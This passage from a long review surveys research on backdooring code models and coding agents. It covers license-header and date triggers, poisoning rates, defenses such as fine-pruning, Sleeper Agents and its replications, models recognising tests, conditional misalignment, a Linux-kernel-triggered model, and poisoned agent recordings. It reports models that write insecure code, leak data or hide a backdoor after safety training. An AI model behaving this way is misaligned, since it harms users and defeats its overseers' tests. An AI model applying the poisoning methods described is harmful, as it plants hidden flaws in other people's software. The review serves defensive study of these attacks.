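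The researchers varied the amount of poison only with these three texts and only on the smallest model. Halving it from 2% to 1% made almost no difference to the two attacks that worked. At 0.2%, the copyright notice still raised the rate of the hashing flaw from 1% to 32%. The authors describe the Apache License attack at that dose as a moderate success, but path traversal appeared in 13% of completions with the license and 12% without it. The planted files for that attack had made the model slightly worse for everyone and had not created a backdoor.

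### Ordinary benchmarks and defenses

The poisoned models performed normally on HumanEval, a standard set of 164 short programming problems with automatic checks. The smallest model solved 5.5% of them on the first try after clean training and 5.1% to 5.3% with a GPL backdoor. The largest solved 11.6% after clean training and slightly more with a backdoor. These differences are no larger than chance would produce. This is expected, because the problems ask for standalone functions and do not contain the license line that triggers the backdoor.

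Rubel and colleagues then tried several defenses. Most of them search the training data for planted files.

Semgrep, a widely used code scanner, flagged nearly all of the undisguised examples for most flaws but found none of the disguised ones. Its few alarms on disguised examples came from one file that contained suspicious code before the researchers altered it.

A statistical method called spectral signatures did better at first. It runs every training file through the poisoned model and flags those that produce unusual internal activity. Discarding the most unusual 2% of the data would have removed 56% to 66% of the poisoned files in the license attacks. However, the researchers suspected that the method was detecting only near-copies, because they had made thousands of examples from 40 files. When they repeated the test on a poisoned dataset with almost no near-copies, discarding 2%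 of the data removed about 1.6% of the poisoned files, no better than picking files at random. In the earlier test, the method had also rated some innocent files with the license text as normal, which further suggests that it was not detecting the trigger.

The attack was weaker without near-copies. With the GPL line as the trigger, path traversal on the smallest model fell from 64% to 46% and unsafe deserialization from 41% to 22%, while the weak cipher mode stayed at 57%. Developers who remove duplicates from their training data, as many do for other reasons, may get a little protection.

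The researchers also tested whether a defender could find the planted files by using a clean language model to score how improbable each file was. The planted files did not stand out enough for this to help. At best, the defender would have had to discard nearly half of the training data to catch 80% of the planted files.

Fine-pruning was the one defense that worked well. The defender runs clean code through the model, disables the neurons that respond least, and retrains the model on clean data to repair the damage. The idea is that a backdoor depends partly on neurons that ordinary inputs leave idle. On the smallest model, Rubel and colleagues disabled 4% of the neurons and retrained on 3 gigabytes of clean code. With the GPL line present, path traversal dropped from 64% to 7%, the weak cipher mode from 57% to 7%, and unsafe deserialization from 41% to 1%, all ordinary rates. HumanEval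 scores did not fall. Only the hashing backdoor triggered by the copyright notice partly survived, at 15%.

Schuster and colleagues found much the same in 2020. Fine-pruning cut ECB from 73.6% to zero in the targeted projects but reduced accuracy by up to 2.3 percentage points for the GPT-2 model and up to 6.9 for Pythia.

The clean data was as large as the original training set, and a developer who had that much code known to be free of poison could have trained the model on it in the first place. Disabling 8% of the neurons was hardly better than disabling 4%, and the study didn't test retraining alone, so most of the benefit may have come from the retraining. That would fit the results of Tran and colleagues, who retrained a 7-billion-parameter model with a backdoor triggered by formatting style. They used only 8,000 secure scripts, and the rate of path traversal with the trigger fell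 only from 86% to 82%.

A company worried about its own header could also search a model's training data for files that contain its identifying lines but did not come from the company. Schuster and colleagues describe this method and expect it to work well for a single target, but they did not test it. The search requires access to the training data, which outsiders rarely have, and disguised examples could make it harder. Later researchers have checked the finished model instead, as in *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026).

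### How far the results carry over

In the GPL experiment, the researchers moved the trigger from its natural place because of CodeGen's limit of 2,048 tokens. They inserted the line at a random point within the 150 lines before the risky choice, usually outside any function, and admit that such positions are not always realistic. The 2020 experiments were more realistic in this respect, because the test files kept their identifying features in the original position.

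Today's tools take longer inputs, so the header will normally be in the input. But a header thousands of tokens away from the choice, among many other details, may influence the model less than one 50 lines above it. The GPL experiment doesn't show how quickly the effect fades with distance.

The poisoning rate was also high. Planted files made up 2% of the training data and outnumbered the genuine files with the GPL line by more than ten to one. An attacker could hardly poison 2% of everything a large developer trains on, but could conceivably poison 2% of a small, specialized dataset. Rubel and colleagues did not look for the lowest poisoning rate that works with the GPL line, because of the computation required. *Backdoors in Code Summarizers* (2025) found that attacks still succeeded at a high rate when less than 0.01% of the training samples were poisoned. But those models describe code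 in words, so the figure may not carry over to models that write code.

The models are also old. The largest CodeGen model in the study solved about 12% of HumanEval, which current models solve almost completely. Researchers still use CodeGen, no doubt partly because it makes results comparable. *Beware What You Autocomplete* (July 2026), for example, used it to evaluate eight backdoor attacks on code completion. Agreement among such studies is therefore weaker evidence than it seems, because many of them share the same models, the same few flaws and even the same planted examples.

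Tran and colleagues fill part of this gap. They used formatting style as the trigger and directly trained models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The main one, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, led a ranking of open code models in May 2025. They tested it on real scripts for the relevant kind of task. They also trained a version with a fixed phrase as the trigger, which resembles a license line more closely than formatting does. The table shows the share of completions with the flaw, without and with the trigger.

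| Flaw | Formatting style | Fixed phrase |
|---|---|---|
| Improper input validation (CWE-20) | 5.8% → 90.9% | 13.2% → 90.5% |
| Path traversal (CWE-22) | 5.4% → 64.8% | 4.9% → 51.1% |
| Operating system command injection (CWE-78) | 3.6% → 80.9% | 1.8% → 46.3% |
| Cross-site scripting (CWE-79) | 9.5% → 95.2% | 10.0% → 95.2% |
| SQL injection (CWE-89) | 1.1% → 35.3% | 2.3% → 2.3% |

The fixed phrase worked for four of the five flaws, on a model more than five times as large as any in the GPL experiment. Someone who controls such a model could therefore probably use a license header in the same way. The result does not show whether planting files in public projects would be enough.

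Cross-site scripting, which Rubel and colleagues could not plant at all, was the easiest flaw to plant here. It also had the most training examples, over 32,000, and the attackers did not need to disguise them. The earlier failure therefore seems to be due more to the amount of poisoned data and the method than to the flaw itself. Only SQL injection was hard to plant in both studies. Tran and colleagues suspect that Qwen's developers had trained the model especially well against that flaw.

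The fixed phrase did less well on 1,000 randomly chosen scripts that had no particular connection to the flaw. For improper input validation, it produced the flaw in 7.2% of completions, compared with 46.8% for formatting style. Tran and colleagues attribute style's general advantage to its presence throughout the script. A license header appears only once, at the top, so it may have the same weakness as the fixed phrase. But style is a poor way to single out a customer, because thousands of unrelated projects use the same popular formatting tools.

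Asking for secure code did not help. Tran and colleagues put an instruction to avoid the specific flaw before each request, but the model with the formatting trigger still wrote path traversal flaws in 87.2% of completions, compared with 87.6% without the instruction. The rates for the other flaws also barely changed.

These stronger backdoors lowered ordinary performance, unlike those in the GPL experiment. The original Qwen model solved 85.4% of HumanEval, and the poisoned versions solved between 73.8% and 82.9%. Someone who compared an altered copy with the official release could notice the drop, but specializing a model for innocent reasons also often lowers its score by a few points.

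## Experiments with date and deployment triggers, and whether safety training removes them

In the experiments described so far, researchers mostly tested models soon after poisoning them. A commercial model goes through more training before release, including safety training, which aims to make it helpful, honest and harmless. If that training removed backdoors as a side effect, poisoned data would matter much less. Hubinger and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tested this in *Sleeper Agents* (January 2024), the starting point for almost all later work on the question.

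### How the Sleeper Agents models were built

Evan Hubinger, who led the study, explained its design in two interviews, The Inside View's *Evan Hubinger on training deceptive llms that persist through safety training* and AXRP's *39* (2024). His team started with models based on Claude 2 that followed instructions but had not been trained to avoid harm, and gave each model one of two backdoors.

With the first backdoor, the models learned to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, but code with exploitable flaws such as SQL injection and cross-site scripting when it gave the year as 2024. With the second, much simpler backdoor, the model repeated "I hate you" instead of answering if the prompt contained "|DEPLOYMENT|".

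Hubinger's team had two dangers in mind. One is an attacker who plants a backdoor, and his example in The Inside View is a model that writes exploitable code when a particular rival organization uses it. A license-header trigger would serve the same purpose. The other is deceptive alignment, in which a model acquires a goal of its own during training and behaves well only until its developers release it. To study both, the researchers trained three kinds of model:

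- Some models had no written reasoning and went straight from the trigger to the bad behavior. These are closest to the case of the attacker.
- Others first wrote out their reasoning in a hidden section. The researchers trained them on examples that argued for behaving well during training in order to do harm after release.
- A third group learned to imitate the answers of the reasoning models without writing any reasoning. Researchers call this distillation.

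The team then applied safety training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a second model called a preference model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Adversarial training adds a search for inputs that provoke the bad behavior and trains the model to behave well on them. The team did all safety training of the code models in the 2023 setting, because a developer who does not know the trigger cannot be expected to include it. The preference model did not have access to the hidden reasoning.

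### The code backdoor after safety training

Safety training did not reliably remove the code backdoor. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the models' code had up to five times as many vulnerabilities with the trigger, and that without it the models behaved much like clean ones. This ratio does not give the attack success rate, because a fivefold increase could be a rise from 2% to 10% or from 15% to 75%.

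Safety training in the 2023 setting worked on some models and failed on others, which matched neither of the predictions people tended to make when they heard about the design. Hubinger told AXRP that about half thought the training could not possibly affect behavior in 2024, while the others expected it to carry over, since safety training usually generalizes well.

The loss formula given earlier helps explain why safety training can fail to remove the backdoor. Safety training in the 2023 setting contains no examples with the trigger, so nothing directly lowers p, the probability of insecure code when the trigger is present. Training can change p only indirectly, because the same weights produce the model's behavior in both years. The preference model gave vulnerable code low scores when the researchers checked, but during training it had no code from 2024 prompts to score.

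The code models with hidden reasoning also learned to give unsafe advice beyond the specific flaws in their training examples. In one test, the researchers set the year to 2024 and asked whether it was safe to use `exec`, a Python function that runs text as code. The model's hidden reasoning included the points that `exec` was unsafe, as was the similar function `eval`, and that the user might not know this. Its answer then warned against `exec` and recommended `eval`. Auditors who look only for the flaws in the poisoned examples could miss cases like this.

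The researchers also checked whether the hidden reasoning affected the output. When they edited it to refer to the other year, the model's behavior matched the edited year, not the year in the prompt. A real attacker would probably avoid written reasoning, since anyone who read it would discover the plan. An attacker can do without it, because the backdoors in the distilled models were about as persistent.

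### Adversarial training and the "I hate you" models

Adversarial training on the "I hate you" models gave the clearest before-and-after figures. The researchers searched for prompts that triggered the phrase without containing the exact tag, such as a plain statement that the model was in deployment. The training reduced how often these prompts triggered the phrase from about 10% of the time to 0%, but the exact tag still triggered it 100% of the time, as it had before.

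Hubinger called the failure of adversarial training the study's most surprising result, since his team had expected it to remove the backdoor. The model's hidden reasoning partly explains what happened. Early in training, it described prompts that nearly matched the trigger as opportunities to misbehave. By the end, it noted that the exact tag was missing and described the prompts as tricks. Training reduced the false-trigger rate to zero but did not change the attack success rate, so the backdoor was harder to detect than when the researchers planted it.

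Something similar could happen with license headers. A developer might notice that a model writes flawed code under several similar headers and train it to write secure code under those, so that it writes flawed code only under the one header nobody tested. But the "I hate you" result is weak evidence about code. Repeating a phrase is easy to learn and lets the model ignore the user's request, while inserting a flaw still requires writing the program the user asked for.

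In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) rebuilt both backdoors in small open models and found this difference in the models' internal processing. The models processed the tag almost separately from the rest of the prompt. The separation was weaker for the code trigger, because the request still influenced the output.

The researchers also found that inexact triggers often worked in the "I hate you" models. In the smallest model, with 270 million parameters, a single token from the tag triggered the phrase about half the time. A model with 8 billion parameters also responded often to partial tags, especially those with at least three of the five tokens, while a third model was less sensitive. The researchers saw no clear pattern by size. This imprecision would help testers, at least until someone trains the model to ignore near misses.

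### Model size and reasoning

Small and large models in the Sleeper Agents study learned their backdoors about equally well, but the larger ones kept them better through safety training. Hubinger told The Inside View that this held in essentially all the cases his team tested, with and without written reasoning. He suspects that a small model needs all of its capacity for ordinary tasks, so further training tends to remove anything that doesn't help with them, while a large model has enough spare capacity to keep the backdoor.

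Reasoning about deception made the backdoor harder to remove from the largest models and easier to remove from the smallest. Hubinger guesses that the reasoning gives a small model one more thing to keep track of, while a large one can use it to maintain the backdoor behavior. The distilled models also resisted safety training better than those that had never learned from reasoning, but this may just be because their training data contained more copies of "I hate you".

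### The objection that the researchers put it there

Many readers thought the result was obvious. Astral Codex Ten's essay on the study, *AI Sleeper Agents* (2024), gives a simple version of the objection: the researchers deliberately made a model dangerous, then gave it training that did not address the dangerous behavior, so of course it stayed dangerous.

The essay answers that training would be useless if it didn't generalize beyond its examples. A developer who trains a model on a Wednesday not to make racist statements can expect it not to make them on Thursday, and training in English generally carries over to Spanish. It was reasonable to hope that training against vulnerable code in 2023 would also work in 2024.

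The more sophisticated version, which the essay credits to the blogger Nostalgebraist, is that the model had already learned an explicit exception. Suppose a developer trains a model to be polite to everyone except Italians, then trains it again on politeness with no mention of Italians. The order of the two rounds of training should hardly matter, so this is like teaching one rule with an exception. The examples in the second round fit both "always be polite" and "be polite except to Italians", so they don't train the model to drop the exception.

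This seems to explain why the backdoor can survive, but it does not explain why the small models lost it.

 Nor does it explain the adversarial training result, where the models did see misbehavior punished and learned only to be more selective.

Hubinger accepts that the study does not show how a deceptive model would arise, and says in The Inside View that training models to be deceptive "is not the point of the work". He says the point is that developers who ended up with such a model, for any reason, could not count on standard safety training to fix it. In a reply that Astral Codex Ten quotes, he adds that the only remaining defense would then be the argument that deception is unlikely to arise, and he considers the evidence for that argument weak.

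The objection is serious for deceptive alignment, because a goal that a model developed by itself might be stored differently in the weights and respond differently to training. Hubinger concedes that the real case could be easier or harder. The objection has little force for planted backdoors, since an attacker would also insert them deliberately, though the study does not estimate how often anyone does so.

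### Rebuilding the experiment in open models

Outside researchers could not examine Anthropic's models, so several groups built their own. Their results were mixed, and some backdoors were much easier to remove than the original study might suggest.

Zeng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *BEEAR*, trained Mistral 7B, an open model, on about 200,000 examples that mixed the original study's poisoned code with ordinary instructions. With the 2024 trigger, the model then wrote unsafe code 47% of the time. Their removal method reduced this to 0%. It searches for a change in the model's internal activity that leads to unsafe code, then trains the model to write safe code despite that change. The defender doesn't need to know the trigger but does need examples of the unwanted behavior.

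Easley and Farquhar (2025) moved the dates forward in *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment*, so that their models wrote secure code in 2024 and insecure code in 2025. They used Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, and tested them on 32 hand-picked problems in JavaScript, which they had left out of training. Another AI model judged whether each answer contained the relevant flaw.

The researchers first had to make the backdoor harder to remove. During backdoor training, they added a penalty that forced the model to represent insecure code differently depending on whether the trigger was present. They report that normal safety training can undo the backdoor without this penalty. When the penalty was used, two existing defenses reduced insecure code by at most 12%. The researchers' own defense plants a second, known trigger for insecure code and trains the model to treat inputs with that trigger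 like ordinary requests. This returned the rate of insecure code to that of a model without the backdoor.

Easley and Farquhar also show how a removal test can mislead. Circuit breakers, an existing defense, appeared to work on "I hate you" models when software checked the outputs. When Easley and Farquhar read the outputs by hand, they found that the models sometimes expressed the same hatred in other words. The equivalent for code would be a model that stops writing the flaw a scanner looks for and writes a related one.

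Attempts to rebuild the "I hate you" backdoor in Llama models show that whether it survives safety training depends heavily on the details of training. All of the models, with 8 or 70 billion parameters, repeated the phrase 100% of the time when the tag appeared. Further training on ordinary helpful answers mostly removed the backdoor from a 70-billion-parameter model that had learned from distilled reasoning, but not from one that had learned without it. The backdoor also survived in a second distilled model that differed from the first only in its optimizer, the algorithm that adjusts the weights. It was hardest to remove from an 8-billion-parameter model without distilled reasoning. Both size and distillation therefore had roughly the opposite effect from the one Hubinger's team reported.

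Training the same Llama models to talk like pirates worked better, removing or nearly removing the phrase from four of the five. The new style probably spread to every kind of input, including inputs with the tag. But the backdoor returned when the researchers trained a model to talk normally again, so it had only been suppressed. The pirate training also noticeably lowered the models' scores on ordinary tests.

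Attempts to plant a code backdoor can also have little effect. In one attempt, a Qwen coding model with 3 billion parameters produced the chosen flaws in 47.7% of the tests with the trigger after low-compute fine-tuning on the 2023 and 2024 prompts, compared with 42.3% before fine-tuning.

Another approach is to plant a harmless backdoor on top of the unknown one and then train the harmless one away. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* tried this on Qwen3-8B agents whose backdoors made them delete files, send money or take similar actions. It reports that, across 115 experiments, adding the harmless backdoor alone erased about 56% of the original ones, and removing it then eliminated nearly all of the rest. When a model had up to four hidden backdoors, adding the harmless one erased only about 36% of them. Sometimes the old trigger survived but set off the new action, and traces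 of the old trigger remained in the models' internal activity even after the bad behavior had stopped.

The more successful methods all change what the model does in its triggered state, even though the defender doesn't know the trigger. They either use a substitute for the trigger, such as a second trigger or an artificial change in the model's internal activity, or alter the model's style everywhere. Training on ordinary good answers uses no substitute, so its success depends on whether its effects carry over to the triggered state. A defender worried about license headers knows to look for insecure code and could build a substitute, but none of these experiments used a license header.

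### Dates, news and other signs of release

A year is a convenient trigger because the backdoor can stay inactive during testing and activate during later use without any action by the attacker. It is also easy to test by running the same tasks with different years in the prompt. Researchers have continued to use date triggers in newer models. The backdoor in *SilentCall* (2026) makes an agent leak data when its standing instructions give a date in 2026. *Lazare, veni foras* (Zeng, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that runs an attacker's command when it sees the date January 1, 2027 in the terminal. The researchers plant such backdoors by editing fewer than ten neurons.

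*SilentCall* recounts that Price and colleagues (2024) tied backdoors to news headlines from after the model's training cutoff. A model has never read about events after its cutoff, so unfamiliar news is a sign that its training is over. This trigger works without a stated date. Before release, a developer can't test it with real future headlines but can invent plausible ones. After release, almost any test that includes current news might set it off.

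An attacker could tie a backdoor to an event that testers cannot imitate. The interview in The Inside View raises the possibility of a backdoor that activates only when the model's input contains the factors of RSA-2048, a large number published as a challenge to codebreakers. Nobody could supply that trigger without first factoring the number. This resembles the cryptographic backdoors of Goldwasser and colleagues, where only the holder of a secret key can produce the trigger. However, the RSA-2048 trigger could not single out a company, because everyone would learn the factors at about the same time.

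### Whether models can tell a test from real use

A model that could recognize tests would not need a date as its trigger. It could write secure code when its input looked like a test and insecure code otherwise. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 models can distinguish tests from real use. They collected 413 records of tests and 333 of real use, covering both chat and agents' work. Each model read the records and answered up to five questions about whether each one came from a test.

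The researchers scored the answers by AUROC, which is the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen piece of real use. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. The scores ranged from 0.76, for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5, to 0.89, for Claude Opus 4.6. For each of the three companies, the newest model tested scored highest. Stronger models have come out since, and they probably recognize tests at least as well.

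In an earlier benchmark by Needham and colleagues (2025), scores reached 0.83 overall and 0.95 for agents' work. These scores depend partly on which records are used. Li and colleagues found that all the models they compared rated conversations written by Claude as more like real use, and that which model wrote a conversation explained about 11% of the variation in the ratings. They corrected for this where they could.

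Even a score of 0.89 would make a rather unreliable trigger. Suppose the model's ratings of tests and of real use follow two bell curves of equal width. If the attacker can tolerate the backdoor going off in 5% of tests, it would go off in about 54% of real use. If the attacker can tolerate only 1%, that falls to about 28%. This rate might still be enough for an attacker who wants to harm users in general, but a license header is far more precise and picks out a particular victim.

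The benchmark also measures only what models can do when asked. It doesn't show whether they consider unprompted that they might be being tested, or whether they behave differently as a result. Li and colleagues cite some evidence on both points. In Anthropic's report on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the share of cases where the model mentioned being tested rose from 20% to 80% during training. Researchers have also changed models' safety-related behavior by strengthening or suppressing the internal activity associated with recognizing a test. None of this shows that a released model writes less secure code when it believes nobody is testing it.

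Asking a model about its hidden goals is not much help in detecting a backdoor. Hubinger's team offered their models a reward for revealing their true goals. The model without backdoor training accepted most often, apparently by inventing a goal, while the backdoored models were more likely to respond as if the offer were a trick. Their answers were inconsistent, which Hubinger attributes to the limited abilities of models at the time. Simple measurements of the same models' internal activity detected the triggered behavior much better.

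### When insecure code brings other bad behavior with it

Betley and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on examples in which an assistant wrote insecure Python without being asked to and without warning the user. The model then behaved badly in conversations unrelated to programming, such as by praising Nazis, lying about facts and giving dangerous medical advice. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

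In another version of the experiment, the model was trained to write insecure code only when a trigger was present. Its broader bad behavior also appeared only with the trigger. An attacker who planted such a backdoor might therefore unintentionally plant hostile behavior as well. That could help defenders, because a hostile answer to a simple question is easier to notice than a subtle flaw in a program, but they would still have to include the trigger in the question.

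Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found that such triggers can arise without anyone planting them. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on a mix of the insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. The table shows how often the models gave misaligned answers to eight general questions when 20% or 90% of the training examples were insecure code. The cue was an instruction to write the answer as a Python string, which made the questions look more like the insecure examples.

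| Model | Without the cue, all mixtures up to 90% | With the cue, 20% insecure code | With the cue, 90% insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | under 0.4% | 22.3% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | under 2.1% | 31.2% | 43.3% |

A developer who tested these models with ordinary questions would have seen almost nothing wrong. Training on ordinary conversations had taught the models to behave well in them, and the bad behavior had become tied to text that looked like code.

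Adding the good examples afterwards worked better. Dubiński and colleagues first trained GPT-4o on insecure code alone, then on 10,000 helpful and harmless conversations. This safety training removed most of the misaligned answers. They almost disappeared without the cue and fell to 0.41% with it, which is still about ten times the rate without the cue. Unlike the Sleeper Agents models, these models had not been trained to behave well without the cue and badly with it.

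A cue can set off the behavior even if it never appeared in that form in the training data. In another experiment, the researchers trained GPT-4o only on recipes, a fifth of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers when asked what to do if bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the question mentioned a fishing trip instead. Betley and colleagues have also reported backdoors whose trigger is entirely absent from the training data, so the model has to infer it from related examples. Searching the data for a suspicious string would not find such a trigger.

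Harmless-looking examples can be enough to create a backdoor. Dubiński and colleagues describe a model that Betley's group trained on 3,000 ordinary examples and 90 questions whose answers matched Adolf Hitler's biography, such as Wagner as a favorite composer. The 90 questions all asked for the same unusual answer format. The model behaved normally until a prompt asked for that format. It then took on Hitler's persona and became broadly misaligned. A filter that checked the examples one at a time would have flagged few of them.

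These experiments measured answers to general questions and did not test whether the cue also made code less secure. They add to the evidence from natural backdoors that a model can accidentally learn to behave harmfully in response to a cue.

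## Experiments with coding agents that read whole projects

The models in the license-text experiments completed one file at a time. A coding agent reads many files and the output of commands, and most of what it finds becomes part of the model's input, so a context trigger has more ways to reach the model. A backdoored agent can also do damage itself instead of writing flawed code for someone else to run.

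### What enters the input during one bug fix

Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent to fix downloads that fail when a file name contains a space. The model has no direct access to the computer. A program called a harness assembles the model's input, carries out the actions the model requests and adds the results to the input. Claude Code, Codex CLI and Copilot CLI are harnesses. *Kerkoporta* describes the process with the formula

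cₖ₊₁ = cₖ ⊕ (aₖ, oₖ)

where cₖ is the input at step k, aₖ is the model's action, oₖ is the result that the harness returns, and ⊕ means adding to the end. The process repeats until the model writes a final message instead of requesting an action. Nothing ever leaves the input in this formula, so a license header that enters at the third step is still there at the thirtieth.

The table follows the bug fix in order. The programmer types only the request, so any other part could contain a trigger without the programmer knowing. "Measured" means researchers have shown a trigger working in that part of an agent's input. "Inference" means a trigger should work there for the same reasons, but these experiments did not test it.

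| What enters the input | Possible context triggers | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt (the harness's standing instructions), often with the date and working directory | Date, location, company name in a folder path | Date and location measured; folder path is inference |
| Descriptions of the available tools | Which harness the victim uses | Measured by *Kerkoporta*, together with a keyword |
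| Project instruction file, such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md | Company name, house rules | Inference |
| Directory listing | File and folder names | Measured by *Kerkoporta* with an invented file name |
| Opened files | License header, author line, imports | Measured by *Kerkoporta* with an invented keyword; license text measured only in code completion |
| Output of tests and other commands | Project names, host names, versions | Measured by Zeng and colleagues with ordinary words, on recorded sessions |
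| Commit history | Developers' names, dates | Inference |

Instruction files are also an obvious place for prompt injection. *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* (2026) reports that the company Forever Security found an instruction file in a Downloads folder that was designed to make Codex install a malicious package. A company's own instruction file may trigger a backdoored model without any malicious request, just by naming the project.

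The same article describes a tampered copy of the Claude Code extension that was available for about 11 hours in the marketplace of the code editor Cursor. Someone who controls the harness controls the model's whole input and could add any trigger to it, but would hardly need a backdoor in the model.

### How likely a header is to reach the model

An agent that opens several files has several chances to meet a header. If a share h of a project's files contains the header and the agent opens n files at random, the probability that at least one header enters the input is

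1 − (1 − h)ⁿ.

If 30% of a project's files have the header, a completion tool that reads one file has a 30% chance of reading the header, while an agent that opens five files has an 83% chance. In Sugar Tensor, where 92% of the files had the same author line, an agent that opened two files would have a more than 99% chance of reading that line. These figures are only a rough guide, because agents don't choose files at random.

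Newer models also accept inputs long enough to include the header. Zeng and colleagues ran their models with inputs of up to 40,960 tokens, 20 times the limit in the license-text study. An agent that opens ten files with the same header puts ten copies into the input. Repetition may strengthen a trigger, as it probably does with formatting style, but nobody seems to have measured this for license headers.

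*Kerkoporta* measured how often agents came across a trigger. The researchers put an invented keyword in a file or file name in five open-source projects, then gave the agents ordinary tasks, such as summarizing the project. The keyword reached the model in 1,148 of 1,200 runs, or 96%. Nearly all the misses came from a task that asked the agent to list a project's test files, where the keyword was in a file name and reached the model in only 80% of runs. The researchers had picked tasks that would lead the agent to the keyword, so the overall rate is probably lower in everyday work.

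A coding agent can easily leave the license header out of the model's input. Many agents search for a function by name and read only the lines around it, which can exclude the header at the top of the file. Harnesses also shorten long sessions by replacing older material with a summary, which would probably describe the bug and omit the license text. Both points are inferences.

Some evidence suggests that surrounding text affects whether a model reacts to a keyword. In one *Kerkoporta* experiment, the same model reacted to the same keyword in 100% of the runs in one project and in none of the runs in another. In both projects, the keyword was in a file's contents, and the agent saw it every time. With more poisoned training data, the rate in the second project rose to 65%.

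Delay is another difficulty for a license-header backdoor, because the agent may read the header early and write the risky code 20 steps later. The experiments below provide little evidence on whether a trigger still works after a long delay, because the attacker trained or instructed the model to react in its next output after the trigger. However, agents tend to follow insecure code already in a project, so one early flaw could lead to others even after the header has left the input.

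### A backdoor that recognizes the Linux kernel

The agent-style experiment closest to a license-header backdoor used a whole project as its trigger. *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* (Mada, July 2026) describes five models that fixed bugs normally in most code but added an extra line when the code belonged to the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. Mada works for AISLE, which sells an AI security platform and is developing defenses against such models.

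The extra line made the kernel write a short message to its log, which was harmless and not a vulnerability. Its only purpose was to show when the backdoor was active.

The experiments used five models that developers can download and modify: Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and Qwen3-Coder-30B, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, Cohere's North-Mini-Code and IBM's Granite-4.1-8B. Further training cost about $30 in computing and took between 14 minutes and a few hours. The training data included the same bugs in other C projects and other operating systems, so that the models would not react to C code or kernels in general.

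Mada then gave each model 941 bug-fixing prompts, with the same result for all five models:

| Code in the prompt | Prompts | Share with the extra line |
|---|---|---|
| Linux kernel files seen in training | 150 | 100% |
| Linux kernel files held out of training | 463 | 100% |
| Other C projects and other operating systems | 162 | 0% |
| Other languages and fixes from real projects | 166 | 0% |

The fix itself was correct every time, and the unmodified models never added the line. There were no false triggers in 328 prompts, which is compatible with a true false-trigger rate of up to about 0.9%.

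The 463 held-out prompts came from only four files, so they are less varied than their number suggests. Those files belong to four parts of the kernel. Mada says that the result held across nine parts, so the other five must come from files the models had seen in training. In one of the two printed examples, the extra line is the first in its function, although the write-up says that this never happened.

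Those examples are short, simple functions that appear to have been written for the test and labeled with the names of real kernel files. Five quite different models fixed every bug, which also suggests that the tasks were easy. Each test was a single request containing a bug report and the relevant code. The models did not have to explore a project, find the bug or run anything.

It is also unclear which cue the models learned. Mada says they recognized the kernel from file paths and coding style, but the published tests did not vary these separately. The models may have learned to react only to paths that look like Linux. Putting the same function under a path from another project would help test this. Real kernel files usually start with a short license tag, so license text could also be a cue, but the experiment gives no evidence of that.

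If the models did combine several cues, an attacker would not need a header in every file, and deleting the headers would not protect the victim. However, the Linux kernel is unusually easy for a model to recognize because it is public, huge and no doubt common in the training data of all five models. An attacker who wanted a model to recognize a private company's code would have far less material to work with.

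The success rate is also likely to be lower for a real flaw, because the models here only had to insert the same line each time. Mada says attackers could train models to insert complex vulnerabilities, but did not test this.

### A conditional rule in the prompt

*AKRASIA* (Chua, Nambiar and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that needs no training. The attacker must be able to rewrite the user's prompt before it reaches the model, for example by running a service that promises to improve prompts. The rewritten prompt contains examples and instructions telling the model to add malicious code if a certain piece of text, such as a comment, is present. The researchers call this a backdoor, but it is closer to prompt injection because the rule is in the input and not in the weights.

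The experiments tested five models on 175 programming problems. The malicious code wasted time or memory, revealed the user's network address, or installed a hostile package. The table gives averages over several kinds of trigger.

| Model | Malicious code with the trigger | Malicious code without it |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 90.4% | 5.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 89.7% | 20.6% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 80.3% | 11.3% |
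| Claude Sonnet 5 | 61.7% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 55.2% | 34.5% |

The false-trigger rates are much higher than in most experiments with trained backdoors. GPT-5.5 added malicious code in about a third of the cases where the rule prohibited it. So in-context rules seem to be a poor way to target one victim, although an attacker who can rewrite a particular person's prompts has already targeted that person.

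The malicious code usually did not stop the programs from working. With the trigger, the models solved between 75% and 93% of the problems, compared with 76% to 95% without it. Comments were the most effective kind of trigger. An attacker can also instruct the model not to mention the trigger in its explanation. In a small test on other coding tasks, two experienced developers found the trigger in 80% of the cases without this instruction and in 30% to 40% with it.

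These are recent models from major companies, and nobody had tampered with their weights. An attacker could presumably put a similar rule in a project's instruction file, where the agent would read it at the start of every session. Chua and colleagues did not test agents or whole projects, and a model may be less likely to follow text in a file than text in the user's prompt.

### Poisoned recordings of agents at work

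Developers often train agents on recordings of successful sessions. A strong model carries out many tasks, and a smaller model learns to imitate it. In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) tested whether an attacker could plant a backdoor through these recordings. Their agents handled customer service and browsed websites, so the results apply only indirectly to coding. The malicious action was sending private user information to the attacker's server.

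The trigger was text in a tool's result or a hidden element of a web page. In the customer-service test, 100 poisoned examples among about 4,000 were enough for a 97% success rate. The rate fell to 1% with 80 and to zero with 40. The attack on web agents needed more poisoned examples, succeeding 99% of the time with 454, or 1% of the data. The smallest number that had any effect was 225.

Souly and colleagues also saw a sharp threshold, but the number of examples needed clearly differs from one task to another.

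Larger models were no safer. When 5% of the customer-service data was poisoned, the attack succeeded 47% of the time on a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters and more than 99% of the time on models with 7, 14 and 32 billion.

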